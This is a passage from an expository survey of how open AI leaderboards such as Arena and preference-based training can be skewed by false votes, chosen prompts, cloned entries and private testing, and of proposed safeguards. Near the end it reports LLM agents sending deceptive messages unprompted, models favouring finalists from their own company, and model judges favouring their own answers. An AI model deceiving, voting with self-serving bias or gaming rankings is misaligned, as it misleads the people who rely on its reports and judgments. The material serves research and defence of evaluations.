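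The experiments used the top 20 models in a release of 140,000 Arena votes. Haghtalab and colleagues could not run the method on votes that Arena had already collected, because it chooses each user's next comparison based on earlier answers. They instead simulated 20 groups of users, one for each of the most common prompt types. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the real votes of each type to get that group's typical ranking, and individual users' rankings varied around it.

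When users within a group were very similar, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it was unstable only for the top five, and with wide variation it was stable at every cutoff. The new method was stable in every case. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time and has no comparable guarantee, did slightly better.

These results depend on each simulated user having a fixed ranking of the models. A real person may prefer one model for code and another for poetry, but Haghtalab and colleagues leave such prompt-dependent preferences to future work.

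Local stability also gives organised minorities more influence than the Bradley–Terry fit does. If more than 10% of users claim to prefer one model to all others, every stable top ten must include it, even if those users are insincere. Under Bradley–Terry, the same users could raise the model's average win rate but couldn't guarantee it a place.

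## Protecting open leaderboards from skewed votes, prompts and entries

A company that hires its own raters can check who they are and decide what they see. An open leaderboard lets strangers write prompts and vote on the answers, and it takes its entries from the companies it ranks, so outsiders can influence the votes, prompts and entries.

### Arena's rules and the value of a place

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, and the tenth model had 1,501. By the Elo formula, the leader would win only about 54% of its votes against the tenth model. The scores of the sixth to tenth models were within three points of one another.

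These small gaps matter commercially. The Next Web (2026) called the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for frontier models. Arena also does business with the companies it ranks. When it raised money in January, the company, then called LMArena (2026), said it earned its revenue by selling evaluation services to AI labs and other companies, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put annualised revenue at $100 million in June. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports the October funding round and a new ranking of models by alignment, which covers faults such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena's business with the labs is a good reason to want rules that outsiders can check, although none of this shows that customers get better ranks.

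Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A model can join the public board if people can download it or use it through a public service, or if its developer commits to releasing it within two weeks. Arena lists it after at least 1,000 votes, and the developer of a public model cannot stop a test once it has begun. Developers of unreleased models, however, can test several versions under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw any version.

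Each model on the board has its own rank, with no ties even when margins of error overlap. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a *rank spread*, the range of places a model could hold given those margins. The best place is one plus the number of models whose margin has a lower limit above this model's upper limit. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

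### How far votes, prompts and copies moved models

Fleisig and colleagues measured how much each kind of distortion could change a ranking of 55 models based on about 100,000 public Arena votes.

| Distortion | Most they added | Largest gain | How common large gains were |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models gained more than ten places |
| Chosen prompts, honest votes | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 500 prompts were enough to move some models |
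| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Most gains were between one and seven places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places | Nine models gained more than ten places |

The 45-place gain was an extreme case, and most models gained ten places or fewer from the same combination. Chosen prompts could raise a model's rank even without rare languages. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they involved creativity, mathematics, complexity or specialist knowledge, the largest gain was still 14 places.

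Some models were much easier to move than others. For false votes, the best predictor of how easily a model moved was the number of models within 50 points above it, because a small rise in score can lift a model past many close rivals. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes. Still, one voting strategy could bring 15 different models into the top five.

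New entries can also change a ranking unintentionally. Fleisig and colleagues compared how the other models ranked with and without each family of models, such as all the Claude models. Including one family moved some other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of random votes also moved models, so part of this was chance, but some families had a larger effect than chance could explain.

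All these results come from simulations on public data. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change any model's rank on a live leaderboard. Their main results for false votes assume voters know which models they are judging, although Arena hides the names. Their simulated copies of a model also reuse the original's votes, including any luck in those votes. Real copies would collect their own votes, so the luck would partly average out.

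Larger boards are somewhat harder to skew. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, corrupting the same share of votes produced about the same gain, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the board. They built the larger datasets by resampling existing votes, so they did not test a board with millions of different votes. They reported that Arena's text board had over five million votes, and it has grown since. If the proportion holds, the gains of two or three places that took under 2,000 votes in their data would take up to about 185,000 on the text board as it stood in November. Arena's code and search boards are closer in size to the dataset they tested.

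The total vote count can still overstate how secure a new model's score is, because the model may have little more than 1,000 votes when it joins the list. Requiring more votes before listing a model would make its score harder to move, but readers would wait longer to see its rank.

### Checking voters

Other researchers studied false votes on Arena before Fleisig and colleagues, who report that Zhao and colleagues and a separate team led by Yangsibo Huang studied votes in comparisons that include the favoured model. Min and colleagues extended the work to votes between other models. Leaderboards now use bot detection against such campaigns, but Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection in use against copied models or chosen prompts.

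Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and verify their identity, which would stop one person from voting quickly through many anonymous accounts. A campaign to skew the rankings would then need many real people. But some honest visitors would leave instead of registering, and those who stay might have different tastes from those who leave. They did not test how many votes a leaderboard would lose.

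Verified accounts also make it easier to check voting patterns. An honest voter's choices should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it, so an account whose votes always help the same model is suspicious. The check needs a long voting record. If each honest vote is equally likely to help or hurt a particular model, one in 32 honest voters will help it with all of their first five votes. Among a million honest voters, that is about 31,000 false alarms. After 20 votes each, the expected number is about one.

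Even a long voting record cannot expose every dishonest voter, because a group can spread false votes over many accounts and a single voter can mix them with honest ones. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The check can also flag a sincere voter who keeps asking about a subject that one model handles best. It therefore seems safer to review suspicious votes, or give them less weight, than to delete them automatically.

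A third suggestion is to limit how many comparisons a visitor can skip. Skipping lets a dishonest voter concentrate on the comparisons where a false vote has the most effect. But honest visitors also skip comparisons they can't judge, and a strict limit would push them to guess. A "can't tell" button that still counts toward a visitor's record would be a reasonable compromise.

### Giving groups of prompts a fixed weight

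Checks on voters don't prevent people from skewing a leaderboard through their choice of prompts, because every vote may be sincere. To address this, Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups, for example by language or subject, and weighting the groups equally.

Suppose a model has 1,000 votes in each of ten groups and wins 50% of them in nine groups and 80% in the tenth. Its overall win rate is 53%. If someone adds 1,000 prompts to the tenth group, the pooled win rate rises to 55.5%, a gain of about 17 Elo points. If the groups are weighted equally, the overall win rate stays at 53%.

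Weighting groups equally gives each vote in a small group much more influence. If one group has 20 votes and another has 1,000, a vote in the smaller group counts 50 times as much. A few false votes there could distort the ranking more than they would if all votes were pooled. An organiser should therefore set a minimum size for each group or a maximum weight for any one vote.

Equal weights also change what the ranking measures. If most users write in English, a ranking that weights 40 languages equally does not describe the typical user's experience. Fixing the weights in advance protects the ranking, even if they aren't equal. An organiser could match them to the mix of prompts the ranking is meant to represent, and extra prompts of one kind would then not increase that kind's weight.

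The hardest part is choosing the groups. Someone who wants to favour a model can look for a category the organiser did not separate, such as one kind of puzzle within mathematics. Fleisig and colleagues describe an alternative version of the Bradley–Terry model without fixed groups. It measures how similar the prompts and replies in different comparisons are, and lets similar comparisons share evidence. A hundred near-identical prompts then have less effect than a hundred varied ones. They present the idea as a theoretical contribution, without an experiment, and note that calculating all the similarities may take a lot of computation.

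### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can influence a ranking before their model appears on it by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4, ten that Google tested between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

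The best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because each extra score is another chance to get lucky, which is also why clones are rewarded. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the size of this effect, about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of the results and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

In its reply, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from bell curves whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

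If a model meets evenly matched opponents with well-established scores, the standard error of its own score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* Elo points. The table gives rough estimates of how far, on average, luck alone would raise the best score among several identical copies above their true score.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
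| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's estimate is close to the last figure in the table. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. But a small gain can still matter on a crowded board. Eleven extra points would have brought the November board's tenth model level with the third and fourth.

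Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on the live platform. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. That is correct, since a 17-point gap is ordinary when each margin is about 20 points. But the result also supports the original complaint, because chance alone separated two identical models by several places.

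Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues treat this as a more realistic example of what a developer gains from private testing. Arena considers helping developers find their best model a benefit of the platform. Which view is right depends on whether the winning version is better in general or only better suited to Arena's voters and prompts.

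Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This suggests that a developer with more of Arena's data can train for the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a developer could gain on the real leaderboard.

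Access to that data was unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Part of the disagreement over access was about which models count as open. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for all open models. According to the published paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models that have downloadable weights but are less open in other ways received 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

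The two sides also disagreed about how often Arena showed each model and when it retired models. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Arena had stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

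"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every private result, limit each developer to about three private versions at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, go back to choosing model pairs by statistical uncertainty, and list every retired model. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and says it usually draws public models with equal probability. It still sets no fixed limit on private versions and lets developers withdraw them.

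Arena's main safeguard against lucky scores is to collect new votes after a model is released. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current rules apply to any model that its developer tested anonymously, but they require only "enough" new votes and don't specify a number.

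If a public score combines 3,000 votes from a lucky private test with 3,000 new votes, about half of the lucky gain remains. Hays and colleagues point out that developers cannot benefit from luck in private testing if the platform ranks models only on votes collected after release. This rule would be simple to adopt and check, but it would not stop developers from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Limiting the number of private versions would reduce that advantage, and publishing every result would at least let readers see how many versions a developer had tried.

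### You-Rank-We-Rank

Counting only new votes does not remove the lottery-ticket effect for clones that a submitter releases openly, because each of them collects new votes of its own. Hays and colleagues illustrate this with models of equal quality, each from a different company. If one company enters *k* copies and *n* − 1 others enter one model each, its chance of first place is

*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1).

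With ten companies, three copies raise the chance from 10% to 25%, and ten copies raise it to 53%. The 25% is slightly lower than the 27% that independent draws would give, because the copies also compete with one another.

A company can benefit from submitting copies of its model even if it does not lead the whole leaderboard. Hays and colleagues assume that a submitter values first place in several rankings, such as those for open-weight or low-cost models. They prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps the submitter if the original has a real chance of winning a ranking the submitter cares about and the submitter is not already sure of winning it.

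They estimated the gains by simulating honest votes, using Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as each model's true quality. Some models rose by seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on specialised boards, such as coding and expert questions, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains were smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair, and for the very best and worst models, whose scores are further apart.

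Their remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires each submitter to rank its own models. The platform fits the usual Bradley–Terry strengths, then lowers any score that contradicts the submitter's ranking. If *R̂ₖ* is the fitted score of model *k*, the corrected score of model *j* is

*Řⱼ* = the lowest *R̂ₖ* among *j* and all the models that its submitter ranked above it.

Suppose a submitter ranks its models P, Q and R in that order, and their fitted scores are 1,480, 1,495 and 1,470. P and R keep their scores, but Q drops to 1,480 because it cannot score higher than P. The submitter's best corrected score is always the score of the model it ranked first. If P and Q are clones, the submitter has to choose which to rank first without knowing which will get a higher score by luck, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. The platform does not need to identify clones.

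Hays and colleagues describe the rule as approximately strategyproof for submitters. They state that with *s* votes per pair, a submitter can gain at most O(1/√*s*), meaning some constant divided by √*s*, by submitting anything other than one copy of each model. Four times as many votes would halve this limit. They measure the gain on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means winning every ranking the submitter cares about.

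The proof needs more than a large number of votes. The lemma behind it limits the effect of an extra competitor to

*C*/√*m* + *Cₘ*/√*s*,

where *m* is the number of models. The guarantee therefore requires many models as well as many votes per pair. The proof shows that the constants exist but does not give their values, so it says little about a board with 30 votes per pair.

For boards of that size, the evidence comes from simulations. When submitters' rankings were accurate, clones brought almost no gain on average, although a few models still rose by about two places. The submitters' rankings also added information, so the final ranking was closer to the true order than the ordinary fit, often by dozens of pairs. This advantage shrank when Hays and colleagues introduced errors into the submitters' rankings, and disappeared only when there were about as many wrongly ordered pairs as models.

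Submitters may also have a reason to rank their models falsely. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one can win a ranking the company cares about. If the company ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for the closed model would pull down the open one. The company can prevent this by falsely ranking the open model first, but that could keep the closed model too low no matter how many votes it gets.

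Hays and colleagues offer two ways to limit this problem. One version of the rule corrects scores only when the models' margins of error overlap, so that clear evidence from voters overrides the submitter. The other corrects scores separately within each ranking. Under this version, if every submitter enters one copy of each model, no submitter can gain by giving a false order, even with few votes. But two models can appear in opposite orders on the open-weight and main boards.

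The proofs also assume that all models and votes arrive together. On a live board, a submitter that can add models and revise its ranking after seeing votes could again benefit from hindsight. Hays and colleagues leave this case to future work. Until someone solves it, a platform that adopts You-Rank-We-Rank should also limit how often a submitter can add or withdraw similar models.

### Copies of other models

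You-Rank-We-Rank does not stop a submitter from helping one model by adding copies of another. In the earlier example with seven raters, two clones of C moved B ahead of A. The clones had the same fitted score as C, so the correction would not have changed any score, and B would still have come first. The guarantee assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the votes in this example do not.

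Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting the number of similar entries, which addresses the problem more directly. But the limit has to be strict. In the same example, where a tie counts as half a win for each side, a single clone of C would add 4 wins to A's 8 and 4.5 to B's 7.5, bringing both to 12. The platform also has to decide which models count as similar, although companies have good reasons to release several sizes or versions of a model. And a limit for each company does little if its partners can enter copies on its behalf.

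Fleisig and colleagues therefore also propose changing how the votes count. The fit tends to follow the Borda count, in which a win over any opponent counts equally. Their *harmonic weighting* gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The organiser first ranks the models by their head-to-head results, then multiplies the wins of the model in place *r* by

*w* = (1 − β) + β/*r*.

The setting β runs from 0, which leaves the ordinary fit unchanged, to 1. At 0.75, the first model's wins have a weight of 1, the second's 0.63 and the tenth's 0.33. Wins by copies of a weak model then count for less, so the copies can do less harm to the favoured model's rivals.

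| β | Largest gain from added copies | Average of each model's best gain | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | None |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 7.4% |

The last column, derived from the rank correlations that Fleisig and colleagues report, shows how the weighting changes the ranking when nobody adds copies. They prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it lowers both figures and changes fewer pairs. However, the differences in the average are small and come from one dataset.

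Fleisig and colleagues also cite some evidence from studies of elections in two Pacific island countries. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and researchers documented effective strategic voting and nomination there. The same tactics seem to have much less effect in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version. The two countries differ in other ways, so the voting rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

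Harmonic weighting also makes the scores harder to interpret. If the top two models split their votes evenly, a β of 0.75 makes the first appear to have won 62% of them, so the scores no longer predict how people will vote. Fleisig and colleagues tested the method only against added copies, leaving other kinds of manipulation to future work. For now, an organiser could calculate the harmonic ranking alongside the ordinary one and investigate any model whose rank differs sharply between the two.

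## What can be guaranteed when raters want a particular winner

An organiser can find out who a rater is more easily than what the rater wants. Someone paid to compare answers may hope the trained model will share their politics, and a model judge may favour answers that resemble its own. If the organiser can't screen such raters out, the protocol has to limit what they gain by lying.

### One strategic rater among many

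Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In their setup, each answer has *d* measurable features, and each of *k* raters puts a weight on every feature. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that rater's weight for it. Each rater compares *n* pairs of answers. The developer estimates everyone's weights from these comparisons and trains the model to give answers with a high average value.

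One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can think of as detail and humour. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Answer X scores ½ on both features, and answer Y scores ¾ on detail and 0 on humour. If both raters vote honestly, X is worth 1 in total and Y is worth ¾, so the model learns to give X. But if the first rater votes as if they also disliked humour, with a weight of −1, this cancels the second rater's weight. X then appears to be worth only ½ in total and Y still ¾, so the model learns to give Y, which is worth ¾ to the first rater instead of ½.

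Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group, even when a nearly optimal model is available. In their proof, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Collecting more votes does not help, because the developer only learns the false preference more precisely.

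A fully strategyproof method avoids this, but it is severely restricted. If we treat each possible answer as a candidate, a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Gibbard's later result on lotteries, such a rule must follow a single rater, choose between two preset answers, or choose at random among rules of these kinds.

Suppose each of seven raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other six. Another answer, Z, is worth 0.99 to everyone. A rule that follows one rater, whether fixed or drawn by lot, picks that rater's favourite, which has an average value of 1/7. A rule that can only choose between two preset answers will usually leave Z out if there are thousands of possible answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than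 1/*k* of the best achievable average value, or 1% with 100 raters. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose far less.

### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by restricting which models the developer can choose from. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's votes separately, to estimate that rater's weights. (MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate.)
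2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the votes leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Since each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Give each possible model the lowest value it could have within that range, and choose the model for which this value is highest.

The method assumes that the developer can set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others, so that the possible combinations of features fill a rectangular box. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. This means the raters decide each feature by a majority vote between its two extremes, and no rater can gain by lying in a majority vote between two options.

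An example with three raters shows what happens when the assumption fails.

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on humour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 4 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |

If an answer can be both detailed and funny, the model will make it both, because both traits have positive median weights. The first rater values that answer at 5 and has no reason to lie. But if the only choice is between a detailed draft and a funny one, the funny draft wins because humour has the higher median weight. That draft is worth 2 to the first rater. If they claim not to care about humour, humour's median weight falls to 0 and the detailed draft wins, which is worth 3 to them.

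A leaderboard is closer to the second case, because it ranks a fixed list of candidates that rarely includes every combination of features. The guarantee is therefore more useful for training a model than for ranking finished ones.

Even when the assumption holds, errors in the estimated weights can shift a median and leave a small reason to lie. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, rater *i* can gain no more than

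*C* *κᵢ* √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*),

where *C* is a constant that Kleine Buening and colleagues do not specify. The factor *κᵢ* is small if the rater's comparisons reveal enough to judge every model the developer might choose. Comparisons that only help to judge the best model are not enough, because a false report could lead the developer to a very different one. Raters cannot change *κᵢ* by lying, since the developer decides in advance which pairs they see. Four times as many comparisons per rater would roughly halve the limit.

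If the raters are honest, the chosen model falls short of the best one by an amount that grows with √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in all. The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as raters are added. If a minority cares intensely about one feature, the median and mean can stay far apart however many raters there are.

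### Paying for honesty without an answer key

An organiser can also pay raters for honest answers. If the right answer eventually becomes known, as with a forecast, the payment can depend on accuracy. If it never does, *peer prediction* can base the payment on how each rater's answer compares with another rater's. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work by Miller and colleagues in 2005. Their version required the organiser to know in advance how likely each combination of answers was.

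Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, has the raters supply this information. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The rater then earns a score for the answer,

log(share of raters who gave it / share that raters predicted on average),

plus a bonus for accurate predictions. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. An honest rater should therefore expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

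In the earlier example, three doctors out of seven raters noticed a dangerous error in a medical answer. If the raters had predicted on average that 20% would call it dangerous, "dangerous" would score log(0.43/0.20), or 0.76, and "safe" would score log(0.57/0.80), or −0.34. The truth serum can reward an informed minority that the median would ignore. But its proof requires a large group of raters who start from the same assumptions, and answering the extra question takes time.

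Simpler schemes pay raters for agreeing, but raters can agree on an uninformative answer. Suppose half of all outputs are good and half are flawed, and each of two raters independently judges an output correctly 80% of the time. The table compares a payment of 1 for each agreement with a corrected payment, which subtracts how often the raters agree when judging different outputs.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Simple payment | Corrected payment |
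|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every verdict | 32% | 50% | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every verdict | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both say "good" whenever the output is long | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

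The correction, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, removes the reward for always saying "good". If both raters reverse every verdict, they still earn the same reward as they would for honesty, so they have little reason to arrange it.

The last row shows a more serious problem. If half of the outputs are long and length has nothing to do with quality, two raters who judge only by length earn almost three times as much as honest ones. Model judges could do this without coordinating, since many already favour longer answers.

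A later fix compares answers only across outputs that share the easily spotted signal, here length. Among long outputs, the raters in the last row always say "good" and earn nothing, while honest raters still earn 0.18. *GEM*, a measure from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), can apply this correction to reviews of scientific papers by crediting only what a review reveals beyond the paper's abstract.

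*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a similar correction for people who paste in a language model's answers. It measures what two sets of answers still have in common after accounting for a sample of the model's output. The correction is incomplete, since on one set of preference questions, two sets of GPT-4 answers still scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for random answers. When one set came from GPT-4 and the other from a different model, they scored only 0.06 to 0.07.

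These payments work only on raters who care more about the payment than about who wins. A company that wants a rival to lose can offer its raters more than they would earn by being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical. A payment has no effect on a model judge unless the developer trains the judge to earn it. An organiser can still use the same calculations to find raters whose answers carry little information.

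### Applying peer prediction to written answers

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the corrected payment from simple verdicts to whole texts. They show a language model two texts, such as two summaries or two reviews, and ask whether both describe the same source. A text's score is

share of same-source pairs recognised − share of different-source pairs wrongly linked.

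This estimates the *mutual information* between the texts, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The version of mutual information they use is

½ Σ |*p*(*x*, *y*) − *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)|,

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the chance of seeing texts *x* and *y* together and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is what that chance would be if they were unrelated. For the honest raters in the table, the formula gives 0.18, the same as their corrected payment. A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* states that altering a text without looking at the source again cannot increase this quantity. A writer who distorts an honest report therefore cannot raise its true score.

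Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others deliberately misleading or lazy. The same model then evaluated them, once with the same-source question and once as an ordinary judge of quality. The same-source question clearly separated faithful texts from problematic ones in all ten datasets. The judge did so in nine when it had a reference text, but in only four without one. In three datasets, the judge without a reference gave the problematic texts higher scores on average.

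A harder test was to tell a pair of faithful texts from a pair with one problematic text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same-source question averaged 0.73 and the judge with a reference averaged 0.66. Both did badly on peer reviews, scoring 0.54 and 0.48 respectively.

On one set of summaries, Robertson and Koyejo also made four kinds of superficial change, such as altering capital letters or adding filler characters. The same-source score fell from 0.77 to an average of 0.73, and the judge's score with a reference fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Both lost about 0.04, so the same-source question was still more accurate after the changes mainly because it had been more accurate before them.

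The inequality also doesn't cover a writer who goes back to the source and adds every detail, useful or not. Such a text would share more with other texts about the same source, much as the raters in the table's last row gain by agreeing on length. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge this weakness but did not test it.

Xu and colleagues refine the method by splitting a reference text into separate claims. A language model checks how many of these claims the candidate text supports, then does the same with a reference about something else. The score is the difference between the two, so generic statements that fit any source don't raise it. The researchers tested this and other measures on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 30 tests, they made texts look better without adding content, for example by rephrasing them or making their claims more extreme. In another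 37, they removed or corrupted content, which should lower the score.

| Method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Losses of content it missed (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary model judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Same-source question | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Claim by claim | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

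The claim-by-claim measure resists manipulation and still detects real losses of content. The same-source question also passed every manipulation test, but it missed 15 of the 37 losses, so it may resist manipulation partly because it reacts too little to any change. A method passed a manipulation test if its average score did not rise significantly, and Xu and colleagues note that random variation in their measures can hide real effects.

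However, the claim-by-claim measure agrees less with people than a model judge does. On one set of summaries, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the best model judge. An organiser could rank texts with a judge and use the claim-by-claim measure to look for texts that rank high because of their presentation.

### Whether language models vote strategically

Model judges could also distort a result by voting tactically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well they can do this. Each test gives a model a preference order over three to five candidates, four other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to find whether a false ballot would help and which one would help most.

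The benchmark has 600 elections, and a false ballot can help in exactly half of them. It covers five voting rules: most first places, Borda count, approval, Copeland's rule and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. It also uses four prompts: one asks for a sincere vote, one asks the model to get the best winner it can, one stresses the civic value of honesty, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

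Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the design and its baselines, but no results for any language model. They also found no peer-reviewed study that measures how often language models in this setting find a false ballot that helps the voter. To show any skill, a model would have to do better than a random ballot, which helps the voter in 22% of the elections where a false vote can help, ranging from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting.

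The random figures do not show which rules are safest against a voter who can plan. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100,000 small neural networks, which found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate with limited information and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard.

Elections where lying cannot help are just as informative, because a false ballot there is probably a mistake. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) show in *Engineering Simplicity* that models make such mistakes. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in auctions and school admissions under rules where honesty is always best. In sealed-bid auctions, all four bid, on average, less than the item was worth to them. In school admissions, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A short explanation of why honesty was safe cut this to 0.2%, whereas asking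 the models to think about their opponents made their decisions worse overall.

Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made errors, and more capable models already played almost honestly. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) also found language models more truthful than human subjects in comparable tests. But the models were not always more truthful under a strategyproof rule than under one that can reward lying. An organiser who uses a strategyproof protocol should therefore tell model judges that honesty is safe and explain why.

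A model that can vote strategically on request won't necessarily do so unprompted. It would first need a preference about who wins, and most evaluation prompts don't give it one. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) similarly distinguish requested deception from spontaneous deception.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, looked for the second kind by having GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulation. The prompts did not mention strategy or deception. Agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages 29% of the time, and agents with competing goals did so 22% of the time. Since the agents with the least to gain deceived the most, self-interest alone does not explain the behaviour.

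The closest evidence on unprompted voting comes from *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), in which 49 models played 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Players had anonymous names, and eliminated players voted for the winner. When the two finalists came from different companies, models were still 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the one from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic's. Murphy does not establish why the models voted this way. They may simply have found arguments more persuasive when a model from their own company wrote them.

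### Hiding authors, excluding judges and assigning raters at random

An organiser can reduce the influence of biased raters without changing how the protocol combines votes. Hiding who wrote each output takes almost no effort and prevents people from voting by brand, but it is much less effective with model judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied judges that ranked medical answers, including their own, and measured how much better each judge ranked its own answers than outside judges did. The judges favoured their own answers even when they did not know who had written what. Revealing the authors was expected to strengthen this preference, but it weakened it slightly, by about 8%.

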